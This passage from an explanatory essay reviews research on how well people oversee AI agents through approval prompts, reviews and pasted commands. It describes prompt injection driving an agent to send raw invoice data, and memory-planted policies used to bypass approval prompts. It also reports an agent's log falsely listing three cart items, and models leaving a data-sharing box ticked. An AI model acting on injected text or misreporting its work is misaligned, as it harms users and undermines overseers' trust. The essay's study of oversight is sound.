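where the strength of the evidence is how many times more common a suspicious sign is in dangerous commands than in harmless ones. Suppose a command contains an unfamiliar web address, and such addresses are ten times as common in dangerous commands. If half of all commands are dangerous, the odds are now ten to one that this one is. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance is still only about 1 percent. A developer who notices the address, shrugs and approves will be right 99 times out of 100.

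Whether users should approve a request depends on how much harm it could do. A 1 percent risk is worth taking if they could lose a test file, but not if they could send customer data to a stranger. Users go wrong when they stop looking for warning signs, such as a strange address, because dangerous requests are rare. They then approve the dangerous requests along with everything else.

### When skipping the check makes sense

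Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users are often rational to ignore security advice. Following the advice takes everyone a little time every day, while the attack it prevents harms few people. In Herley's example, an attack hits 1 percent of users each year and takes each victim ten hours to clean up. Averaged over all users, the loss is a tenth of an hour a year, or about one second a day. Any advice that takes more than a second a day to follow therefore wastes more time than it saves, even if it stops the attack completely.

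By this standard, approval prompts often don't seem worth reading carefully. If a developer has a backup of everything and the agent works in a sandbox, careful reading prevents very little harm. In that setting, a user who approves 200 prompts without reading them may be making a better decision than the designer who required them.

But Herley's argument depends on a fairly good estimate of the risk, and there isn't one for agent commands. Developers can't judge it well from their own experience, because a thousand approvals would probably pass without incident even if one command in 5,000 wiped a database. An average can also hide who bears the losses. A contractor who saves ten minutes a day by not reading the requests gets the whole benefit, while the client whose records disappear bears most of the loss. Skipping the check may then be rational for the contractor even though it is bad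 for everyone else involved.

If people weigh pros and cons even roughly, they should ignore some warnings and heed others. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found this pattern in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), which used data that Firefox and Chrome collected from their users on more than 25 million warnings. Users heeded most warnings about malware and phishing sites, clicking through about a tenth of them in Firefox and about a quarter in Chrome. They clicked through more of the warnings about problems with a site's security certificate, a third in Firefox and 70 percent in Chrome.

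Herley's argument can explain part of the pattern. Certificate warnings are usually false alarms, caused by things like an expired certificate on an honest site, so users have reason to treat them lightly. The argument explains the gap between the two browsers less well, because certificate errors should be about equally harmless in both. Firefox required more clicks to continue. It also remembered accepted sites by default, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings and had less chance to get used to them. Design and habituation may explain much of the gap. However, the comparison wasn't a randomized experiment, and the people who chose Firefox may also have been more careful.

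The browser data are somewhat encouraging for agent designers because people did pay attention to a kind of warning that was usually right. But approval prompts are more like certificate warnings, since nearly every one a developer sees is for a harmless step.

### What developers say about their own habits

In *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for these causes among people who use agents at work. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handled requests.

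| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| They focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Fewer than half claimed to read the requests carefully, and a third admitted that their care had declined. In interviews, participants gave possible reasons. One used to worry about permissions but noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". That sounds like habituation, or like someone who has learned that danger is rare. Another found careful reading exhausting. A third said that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster", which is close to Herley's argument. A fourth, with three hours to deliver some work, said they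 wouldn't read anything.

Most respondents also said their attention depends on the request. About 77 percent look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent do so when a request is unexpected. Several interviewees relax when the agent works in a controlled environment. This behavior is consistent with people focusing their limited attention where it matters most.

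Rationing attention this way works only if developers read enough of each request to recognize a deletion. Someone who has stopped looking at the box will miss that cue to read closely. A dangerous step may also have no cue, like `npm run analyze` in the scalex.dev game.

These figures are all self-reports, and the answers are somewhat inconsistent. Seventy percent of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, so at least 22 percent claimed the first without claiming the second. A third admitted becoming less careful, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. The engine-fire simulation is a reason to agree, because the pilots also described a careful rule that they hadn't followed.

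The sample may also overrepresent people with strong opinions about permissions, because Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts, social media and online communities. Survey respondents reported changes over time only from memory. Care doesn't always decline with experience, since one interviewee became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

### Does using agents erode the skill to oversee them?

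The causes so far concern people who could catch a bad step if they looked. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of agents also takes away that ability. They build on *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people with the hardest part of a job while removing the practice that would prepare them for it. An operator who once ran a plant by hand now watches a screen and takes over only when the machine can't handle a serious problem. As the machine improves, the operator takes over less often and so is less prepared to do it.

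Similarly, a developer who no longer writes database commands because a coding agent does will slowly forget what can go wrong with them and lose track of how the project fits together. For example, the agent might propose to delete the `legacy_orders` table, which the tax report needs. A developer who wrote the report may remember this, but one who had the agent write it may never have known.

Mitchell and colleagues summarize their thesis as "oversight degrades the overseer". The best evidence they cite for a loss of skill is a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at clinics in Poland that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found such growths 28 percent of the time before it was introduced and 22 percent of the time afterwards. Because the study was observational, something else may have changed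 at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. The study also measured how well doctors do a task alone, which is related to catching an AI system's mistakes but not the same.

Their other evidence is weaker. One study recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays and found less connectivity between brain regions in those who used a language model. The writers were doing something different at the time, but the study doesn't show that they had lost an ability. Mitchell and colleagues also cite published complaints from developers and a doctor who found it hard to stay engaged. Such accounts can reveal a problem, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, since people whose skills are intact have little reason to write about them.

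Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as a long plan unfolds. Authorizing those actions is harder, but that doesn't show that people get worse at it, and some people improve at hard tasks with practice.

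Developers lose practice when they hand over the work, whether or not they oversee it afterwards, so the slogan is also wrong about the cause. Reading each command closely might preserve some skill, much as reading other people's code teaches programmers something. If so, developers who delegate the work and then skip the check are most at risk of losing skill. The habits that Salerno and colleagues describe would then let bad steps through now and leave people less able to recognize them later.

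Mitchell and colleagues also worry that careless approvals could affect training. Developers of AI models may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training on their approvals could favor agents that write smooth, confident summaries, which would make careless approval even more likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and offer no evidence that it has happened with approval prompts.

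To test the main claim, researchers would have to measure the same developers' catch rates over many months of agent use and compare them with those of similar developers who kept writing their own code. They would also need to tell the developers to look for danger, so that a fall in the catch rate would reflect lost skill rather than lost attention. None of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite did this. The claim is plausible, and the colonoscopy result gives it some support, but it remains a hypothesis for coding agents.

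## Can people judge a request when they do read it?

A developer who sees only a few prompts a day and reads each one to the end would probably refuse most obviously dangerous commands, like the ones in Anthropic's test. They may still approve a bad step, because the request may not include the fact that makes it bad. This problem needs a different remedy from inattention. A more striking prompt can get a person to read the request, but it doesn't add missing information, such as the contents of a file they have never opened.

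### Commands that don't show their effect

Suppose the coding agent working on the web shop wants to delete leftover files and asks to run `make clean`. The `make` tool looks up "clean" in a file called `Makefile` and runs the commands listed under it. In most projects, the entry is something like `rm -rf build/`, which deletes a folder of files that the computer can produce again in a minute. But a colleague may have changed it to `rm -rf build/ uploads/` because test photos kept piling up in `uploads/`. On the live shop's server, that folder holds the product photos that merchants have sent in.

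The prompt reads `make clean` for both versions of the file, so the developer can't tell which version they have, however carefully they read it. Reading the prompt therefore doesn't change the odds of danger.

To find out, the developer would have to open `Makefile`, notice the second folder, and know what it contains on this machine. If the entry runs another script, they would have to open that too. And if the agent edited `Makefile` earlier in the session, the developer may already have approved the change as one line among many.

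People also approve risky requests when the relevant information is in front of them. Most players of the scalex.dev game approved `npm run analyze` even though the game showed the command's script just above the prompt.

### Missing context

A request can be easy to understand but wrong because of something that happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A prompt injection in a vendor's note then leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name doesn't show that the file contains raw rows.

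To measure how much the missing history matters, Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent doing office work. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the prompt, three of which added progressively more information:

| What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | False alarms | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
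| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well, such as the file and recipient | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |

Inattention doesn't explain the 45 percent well, because these volunteers' only task was to approve or deny requests. More information raised the catch rate by half but more than doubled the time per decision. Even reviewers with the full log approved a third of the bad requests, including 10 of the 40 in which the problem was visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient. The fourth version, which stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, did somewhat better.

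With 20 people per version, these rates are rough. The experiment may also exaggerate how much a short prompt leaves out, because the first two groups didn't see the user's original instructions. A real user would have written them and might remember them.

Few people will read a full log of a long task, so they often rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners understand their agents mainly through what they can see, such as outputs, logs and written reasoning, and are less sure what the agents do out of view.

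The agent's account can be wrong, however. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked it to order a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, although the browser, visible on the same screen, showed only two. In another task, the agent had to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. In six runs, it couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three worked out the correct answer.

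### Programmers who check and still miss the flaw

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what happens when people do try to check an agent's work. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some described long exchanges in which they kept answering "yes", "no" or "fix this" until the result ran, without judging the work. Some had decided that a low-stakes task didn't deserve more effort. Others realized only afterwards that they hadn't been checking, including one whose AI had cited an article that didn't exist.

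The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. One task was to add up what each gym member owed. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it had a silent flaw, meaning that it broke one of the written requirements but passed the automated checks. In the last two, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could hand in each task only once the code passed, and the instructions warned them that passing didn't guarantee correct code. Smart glasses tracked their gaze, a watch took heart and breathing measurements, and software logged what they typed and ran. After each task, they rated their confidence in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked it.

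Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent flaws, or 39 percent. The rate ranged from 8 percent, for a flaw that merged back-to-back classes, to 75 percent, for one that ignored refunds, so the overall figure depends heavily on which flaws the researchers chose. Dissanayake and colleagues say that participants readily identified the visible failures but give no detection rate. A rate would mean little, because nobody could finish those tasks until the checks passed. The paper also doesn't report how often participants suspected a flaw in the tasks where the code was correct.

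People who missed a silent flaw were usually sure of their work. In 34 of the 43 misses (79 percent), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when people fixed the flaw and 4.12 when they missed it.

This confidence didn't come from doing nothing. In nearly every task, participants checked something beyond what the study required:

| How far participants got | Tasks, out of 71 |
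|---|---|
| Made at least one extra check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the flaw | 35 |
| Recognized the flaw | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two flaws without going through all of these stages. The biggest drop between stages was 25 tasks, in which participants checked something but nothing relevant to the flaw. Many participants reran the example that came with the task or asked the agent to "check" its own code. In the billing task, those steps would not necessarily reveal that the code ignored refunds. A test with a canceled charge wouldn't either, although cancellations were one of the requirements. To find the flaw, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the total wasn't zero, or spot the mistake by reading the code. In five tasks, participants produced output that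 exposed the flaw but didn't realize what it meant.

A person can therefore feel vigilant and do a lot of checking without ever running the test that matters. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence, averaging 4.14 for flaws they fixed and 3.49 for flaws they missed. People seem to have had some idea of how hard they had checked, but little idea of whether it was enough.

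Neither the gaze data nor the watch data reliably distinguished the people who found a flaw from those who didn't. Time was a better guide. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the flaw and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time may have gone into making the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks they fixed, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

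After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had worked. Participants then fixed 51 percent of the silent flaws, up from 28 percent. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks were relevant, and they understood the results better. One participant said the feedback had made them suspect a trap. Developers rarely get feedback like this at work.

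More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent flaws. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginners weren't correspondingly less confident, so their confidence didn't indicate that the code was beyond them. People who can't program can use the same agents, and would presumably do even worse.

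Skipping review may also leave people knowing less about their own project. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that users who automatically accepted an agent's changes understood the resulting code less well than users who reviewed each file. But people who understand less may also be more inclined to accept changes automatically.

Reviewing finished code is different from approving a command. Participants could see all the code, the tasks were short, and they could run as many tests as they liked. A developer asked to approve `make clean` has less information. But once the developer opens `Makefile`, the second folder may be easier to spot than a silent flaw in a program's logic.

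### Supervising an agent on a manipulative website

Web pages may contain dark patterns, which are features designed to mislead visitors. One example is a pre-ticked box that gives the site permission to share the visitor's data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 imitation shopping, video and social media sites with one dark pattern each. They compared agents working alone, people working alone and people supervising an agent.

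Among the agents, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 each fell for six of the 16 patterns. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noted in their written reasoning that a data-sharing box was already ticked, but left it ticked. Operator did best, avoiding 11 patterns and stopping to ask the user in the other five tasks. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

Next, 22 people did eight of the 16 tasks alone and supervised a recording of Operator doing the other eight. They could pause the recording, let it continue if they approved, or skip the task if they disagreed. Averaged over the 16 patterns, people avoided manipulation 72 percent of the time when working alone and 85 percent when supervising. Tang and colleagues' figures show an improvement in 10 tasks, no change in four and a decline in two, although they write that supervision helped in 14.

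Some of the improvement may be Operator's doing, since it had already avoided 11 of the patterns with no one supervising it. The other five tasks, in which it had stopped to ask, are a better test of the human:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded consent | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
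| Relevant information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

These were the five lowest scores for supervised work, so the agent was handing back the decisions that people were worst at. Supervision still seems to have helped with the first two patterns, but each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

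Supervisors often avoided a trick without recognizing it. They stopped the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting the terms and conditions without scrolling through them. When asked whether they had seen anything manipulative, they said no 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone.

That difference is small, but the interviews suggest it may be due to what Tang and colleagues call attentional tunneling. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one "did not even see other ones". Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Working out what the agent was doing took participants' attention away from the page. The recording may have made this worse, because it showed only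 what the agent had opened.

### Do explanations help?

If a command is hard to understand, a second AI model could explain it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) built an early tool of this kind, *RACONTEUR*, for security analysts. They noted that even experts can struggle with complicated malicious commands. The tool describes each part of a command and then what the whole command is for. Fifty-two computer science students compared its explanations with those of three other models. They preferred RACONTEUR's and rated them the most helpful for telling malicious commands from harmless ones.

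But the students rated how helpful the explanations seemed. Deng and colleagues didn't test whether the students could classify the commands correctly after reading them. They did test GPT-3.5, which classified 81.8 percent correctly using RACONTEUR's explanations. That shows the explanations contained useful information, but not that a person would use it well.

The newer *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) did measure people's judgment, in an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Participants read a short function and an AI-written assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result, and judged whether the assertion was correct. They rejected 49 percent of the incorrect assertions and 26 percent of the correct ones. Their confidence averaged about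 4 out of 5 for both kinds.

Most of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. The researchers had predicted that comments would help, but accuracy was no better overall, even when the comment matched the code exactly. Participants also took about 20 seconds longer with an exact comment than with none. When a comment left something out, participants were less accurate than with an exact comment, yet more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the comments, and newer models would make fewer mistakes. But since even the exact comments didn't help, more accurate comments alone may not be enough.

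Programming experience didn't predict accuracy here, unlike in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference, because participants here judged one dense line of logic, while those in the other study could write and run their own tests.

Explanations can also make people less inclined to investigate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied more on a model's answers, right or wrong, when they came with an explanation. People were also more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

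Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a similar rise in confidence when they tested a clearer screen for reviewing an agent's work. It listed the task's requirements, marked which ones the agent said it had met, and linked each to the evidence. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They were right 77 percent of the time with the new screen and 73 percent with an ordinary log, a difference too small to mean much. They found errors faster with the new screen, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen, compared with 3.6 with the log. The screen showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement.

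None of these experiments asked people to approve or refuse a command after reading an explanation of it. Whether an explanation would help probably depends on where its information comes from. A model given only the text `make clean` will write a fluent, plausible explanation that the command removes old build files. To warn the developer about the merchants' photos, it would have to open `Makefile` and find out what is in `uploads/`.

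## Are people more careful when they run the command themselves?

People who run a command themselves may see information that an approval prompt leaves out. To run `DROP TABLE legacy_orders;`, for example, a developer first has to connect to a database, and many database programs show the database's name next to the cursor. A developer who sees `shop_live` there can still stop before deleting the table. When an agent asks for approval instead, it has already made the connection, and the developer may see only the command.

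Someone who runs commands by hand already has a terminal open, which also makes it easier to check `make clean`, whose text doesn't show which folders it will delete. Typing `make -n clean` lists the underlying commands without running them. A developer could do the same before answering an approval prompt, but they would have to open another window.

None of this helps a developer who pastes the command and presses Enter without looking.

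### Why it might make people more careful

Copying a command, switching windows, pasting it and pressing Enter takes longer than clicking "yes", and the developer can reconsider at any step. They can also edit the command before running it, for example by replacing a wildcard with the name of a single file. At an approval prompt, they would normally have to reject the command and ask the agent for another version.

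Running a command may also make developers feel more responsible for it, because it is harder to see a deletion as the agent's doing once they have pressed Enter themselves. In Skitka's research, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors. Telling students to verify didn't reliably help, but carrying out an act may create a stronger sense of responsibility than being told about it.

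Some developers already keep the riskiest steps for themselves. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed would be "very, very extremely careful" about letting an agent install drivers or change system settings, and would probably make the change personally. Another had seen an agent ask to delete the entire C drive. When an agent wants to delete something, this person asks why, and prefers to do the deletion by hand if the reason is good. Other people may end up doing risky steps themselves because they refuse to give agents permission. In the survey, 56 percent said they would never grant an agent administrator rights, and 23 percent said the same about deletion. If a task needs a permission they refuse to grant, they must do that step themselves or go without it.

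These are stated preferences, and nobody observed how carefully the interviewees acted. They may also be unusually cautious people talking about actions they already considered dangerous. The second interviewee does much of the checking before running the command, by asking the agent for a reason.

"Doing it myself" can also mean either finding and deleting the old files or pasting the agent's deletion command. Only the first requires the developer to know which files should go. The interviewees may have meant finding the files themselves, but an agent that prints a ready-made command encourages them to paste it.

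### Why it might make no difference

Pasting can become a reflex too. Developers often install software by copying a line from a project's website into a terminal, and after a few hundred times this may take no more thought than a click. Pasting takes longer than clicking because the developer has to switch windows, but the extra time helps only if they spend some of it reading the command.

The way the agent presents the command may even make people less careful. An approval prompt is a question with "yes" and "no" as options. When developers run the command themselves, it comes as an instruction from an assistant they asked for help, and that assistant may have been right all day. They have no button for refusing it, so they have to break off the task instead.

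An approval prompt can also offer help that a bare terminal doesn't. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), pressing Ctrl+E at some prompts brings up an explanation of the command and its risk without running it. The user can also deny the request and suggest a safer alternative in a comment. For any command the user didn't write, the handbook recommends asking questions such as exactly which files, account or machine it touches, whether its effects can be undone, and whether it could print a password or key. A developer could ask the same questions about a pasted command, but would have to think of them unprompted or go back to the agent.

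Developers who feel more careful with commands they run themselves may well be more careful, but running the commands themselves may not be the reason. An agent that can run commands usually hands one to the developer only when something blocks it, so the commands developers are handed may be rare and often serious. Rarity alone could keep people alert, since the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment fell as people saw more prompts. If a company replaced every approval prompt with a command to paste, its developers might within a day pay as little attention to the commands as they had to the prompts.

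### The missing experiment

A search found no experiment that compares clicking "approve" with running the same command by hand. Such a trial would not be hard to design. Researchers would randomly assign developers to two groups that do the same job with the same agent. One group would click to approve each command, and the other would copy each command into a terminal and run it. Researchers would plant the same dangerous command at the same point in each session, and the study's terminal would intercept it and record whether the developer had tried to run it.

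The trial would have to be fairly large. Write *p*₁ for the catch rate among people who click and *p*₂ for the catch rate among people who paste. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

If people who click catch 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's experiment, and people who paste catch 20 percent, the trial would need about 530 people per group, making the whole trial about as large as Anthropic's. If pasting doubled the catch rate, about 135 people per group would be enough.

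The researchers would also have to count how many harmless commands people leave unrun. Suppose pasting is such a nuisance that developers skip one command in ten at random. The catch rate would rise from 13.6 to 22.2 percent, although nobody had read anything more closely. The count would reveal this because people would skip more harmless commands too. If they refused 3 percent of harmless commands when clicking, they would leave 12.7 percent unrun when pasting.

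If pasting did help, the researchers could add a third group to find out why. Its members would click to approve, but the button would stay inactive for as long as a paste usually takes. If they caught as many dangerous commands as the people who pasted, the benefit would come from the delay. If they caught fewer, then editing, a sense of ownership or something visible in the terminal might matter. To test whether the terminal matters, the researchers could plant some commands that are clearly dangerous from their text and others that are dangerous only because of the database or folder in which they run. A terminal that displays the database's name should help mainly with the second kind.

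A trial comparing clicking with pasting would need to assign people to one or the other at random, as *Think Before You Accept* (2026) did in an experiment on AI writing suggestions. In that experiment, 65 students accepted or rejected each of eight suggestions, and another 65 did the same but had to write a brief reason for every decision. Because the students were assigned at random, the experiment isolates the effect of having to give reasons.

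A study of this question would also need to hide its purpose from participants. *User Profiles* (2025) includes a study of whether people would follow a website's steps and give it access to their entire disk. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and told them beforehand about the steps they would follow. People who have agreed to follow steps for money may go along with something they would refuse at home. Anthropic's testers are a better model because they didn't know what the study was measuring.

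### Programmers who copy code

Until someone runs this trial, the evidence has to come from related behavior. Long before AI agents, programmers copied code by hand, often from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that found code copied directly from the site in 15.4 percent of Android apps. Of those apps, 97.9 percent had vulnerabilities. The programmers had to select the code, paste it and make it work in their apps themselves, but a lot of insecure code still ended up in the apps.

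That study counted only code that ended up in an app, though, so it missed programmers who read an insecure answer and rejected it. The 97.9 percent is also less striking when compared with another study that Perry and colleagues cite, in which 95 percent of Android apps had vulnerabilities because their developers misused cryptographic tools. The two studies measured different things, but copied code may not have been much worse than the code programmers would otherwise have written.

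Perry and colleagues' own experiment is more useful because it had a comparison group. They gave 47 people, most of them students, five programming tasks with security risks. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and the other 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the internet. The assistant was in a separate panel, and participants had to copy its code into their own solution.

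| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. The group without it was so small that each person accounts for seven percentage points, and the result for all tasks combined narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for participants' backgrounds (*p* = 0.056). The groups differed more clearly on some individual mistakes. In the database task, 36 percent of people with the assistant wrote code that would let an attacker slip commands into the database, compared with 7 percent of those without it.

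On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group did. Those who trusted the assistant more tended to write less secure answers. In the file task, assistant users who wrote insecure answers rated their trust in it at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure answers.

One participant worked on a piece of code at length without checking whether it was safe. The assistant's code for signing a message was missing a line that loads a software library. The participant ran it, worked out the problem from the error messages, added the line, wrote tests and submitted the code once it passed. All of this work went into getting the code to run, and it was still insecure. Another participant, unsure about a detail of the cryptography, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now."

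The experiment offers some evidence that editing matters, because 87 percent of the secure answers required significant changes to the assistant's code. But the chance to edit a command helps little if a developer can't see what is wrong with it, and the participants who knew what to change may have been the ones who would have written secure code anyway. In the database task, participants without security experience copied about 25 percent of the assistant's outputs into their solutions, while those with it copied about 7 percent.

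Everyone who used the assistant had to copy its code by hand, so Perry and colleagues could not compare copying to a single click. Their results suggest that copying by hand isn't enough to make people check, but it might still be better than clicking. An earlier controlled experiment they cite, which covered only C code, was inconclusive about whether an assistant made code less secure.

Codex is also long out of date, so we can't infer much about current models from the size of the security gap. The finding of misplaced confidence is less dated, because Dissanayake and colleagues found it again in 2026.

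### People tricked into pasting commands

Criminals have run something like a large, uncontrolled test of whether people are careful when they run a command themselves. In an attack that security companies call ClickFix, or paste and run, a web page or email shows a false error message or a fake check that the visitor is human, then gives instructions for pasting and running a command that installs malicious software. The victim has to open a system window, paste the command and press Enter, and these steps are supposed to give people time to think.

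In Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025), this was the most common way attackers first got access in the cases that the company's Defender Experts service notified customers about. It accounted for 47 percent of those attacks, ahead of phishing at 35 percent and password guessing at 10 percent.

It is tempting to read the 47 percent as a measure of how often people run commands without checking them. But it counts only attacks that worked well enough for Microsoft's experts to notice, and leaves out everyone who saw the instructions and closed the page. Roughly,

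attacks counted = people who saw the instructions × share who followed them × share of those cases that the experts detected

If the experts detected 1,000 cases and missed none, the victims could be half of 2,000 people who saw the pages, or one in 1,000 of a million. The number of people who see these pages is probably large, and most of them may well have refused to run the command. In a separate analysis of the attacks, Microsoft describes a single advertising campaign that could send tens of thousands of visitors a day, and perhaps hundreds of thousands, to various scam pages, including one of this type.

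The share also depends on whose cases are in the data. Filters stop many phishing emails before anyone reads them, so those attempts never become cases for an expert. A command that users run themselves can get past such defenses, which would raise its share. The same *Digital Defense Report* gives a very different breakdown for the break-ins that Microsoft's incident response team investigated in the 2025 fiscal year. Social engineering of all kinds accounted for 10 percent, with phishing counted separately at 6 percent, and investigators could not identify the way in for 20 percent of cases. Red Canary's *Malicious Copy and Paste* ranks the technique second to phishing in 2025. The security company detected 448 such threats, affecting 13.9 percent of its customers. That percentage counts organizations rather than individual users, so a company with 10,000 careful employees and one careless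 one counts as affected.

Simulated phishing offers a better measure because the organizers know how many people received the message. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), 26 percent of participants clicked the link in a fake phishing email, 17 percent entered their data, and only 11 percent reported the email. If everyone who entered data had first clicked, about a third of the people who clicked stopped there, and the other two-thirds entered their data. This is some of the better evidence that an extra step stops people, but it is still weak, because they may have stopped for other reasons, such as an interruption or something odd about the page.

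How convincing a message is may matter more than how much work it asks for. According to Microsoft's 2025 report, 54 percent of people clicked on phishing emails produced with AI automation, compared with 12 percent for standard ones, although both required only a single click. A coding agent's instructions are also well written, and they concern the exact problem the developer is trying to solve.

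The paste attacks exploit the same frame of mind. According to Red Canary, the victims don't feel tricked because they believe they are fixing a technical problem. A developer who is handed a command by an agent usually is fixing a technical problem, and so has even better reason to run it.

Developers aren't typical victims. Microsoft thinks the attackers rely on most people not knowing the Windows feature that runs the command, which a developer would know. But attackers can also exploit developers' habits. Red Canary describes fake websites from 2025 that imitated trusted programming tools for the Mac and offered what looked like ordinary installation commands, which would not have seemed unusual to anyone used to pasting them.

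None of this evidence measures how often people catch a harmful command before running it themselves. It does show that many people will take several deliberate steps to run a command that harms them, so designers shouldn't rely on those steps alone to make people check. Microsoft (2026) still lists attacks of this type among the main ways criminals exploit people to gain access.

### When the instruction comes from the AI

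The usual advice against these attacks is not to paste commands from strangers. Red Canary recommends teaching employees that no legitimate process will ask them to open certain system windows and paste in unknown commands. That rule is easy to remember, but an agent that relies on users to run commands constantly asks them to break it. The developer has to learn the subtler rule of refusing such commands from a web page but accepting them from the agent.

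The subtler rule fails if the agent got the command from a web page. After a prompt injection, the developer may see an attacker's command in a window they trust, and Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that few people would suspect it.

User execution has one advantage over an approval prompt. Microsoft (2026), in a summary of its latest *Digital Defense Report*, describes tests in which its own security specialists attacked AI systems. In some cases people ignored the approval prompts, and in others the specialists bypassed the prompts by planting a policy in the agent's memory. If the agent has no means of running the command, an attacker can't bypass the user this way. The attacker has to persuade the user to run it, and the agent's good reputation makes that easier.

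People also install harmful AI tools themselves. According to the same summary, malicious browser extensions posing as AI assistants reached nearly 900,000 installs and appeared in more than 20,000 organizations' systems. They collected users' AI conversations, which often contain code and passwords. Installing an extension takes several steps, much like running a command by hand, and these extensions looked like the tools users wanted. As with the paste attacks, the install count doesn't include people who looked at an extension and decided against it.

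### Warnings before a paste

Software can interrupt a person between pasting a command and running it. Windows Terminal, for example, can show a warning when someone pastes more than one line of text. Microsoft's analysis of the paste attacks suggests this may work. Early versions sent victims to a terminal, where the warning "might have deterred" some of them, and the attackers then changed their tactics.

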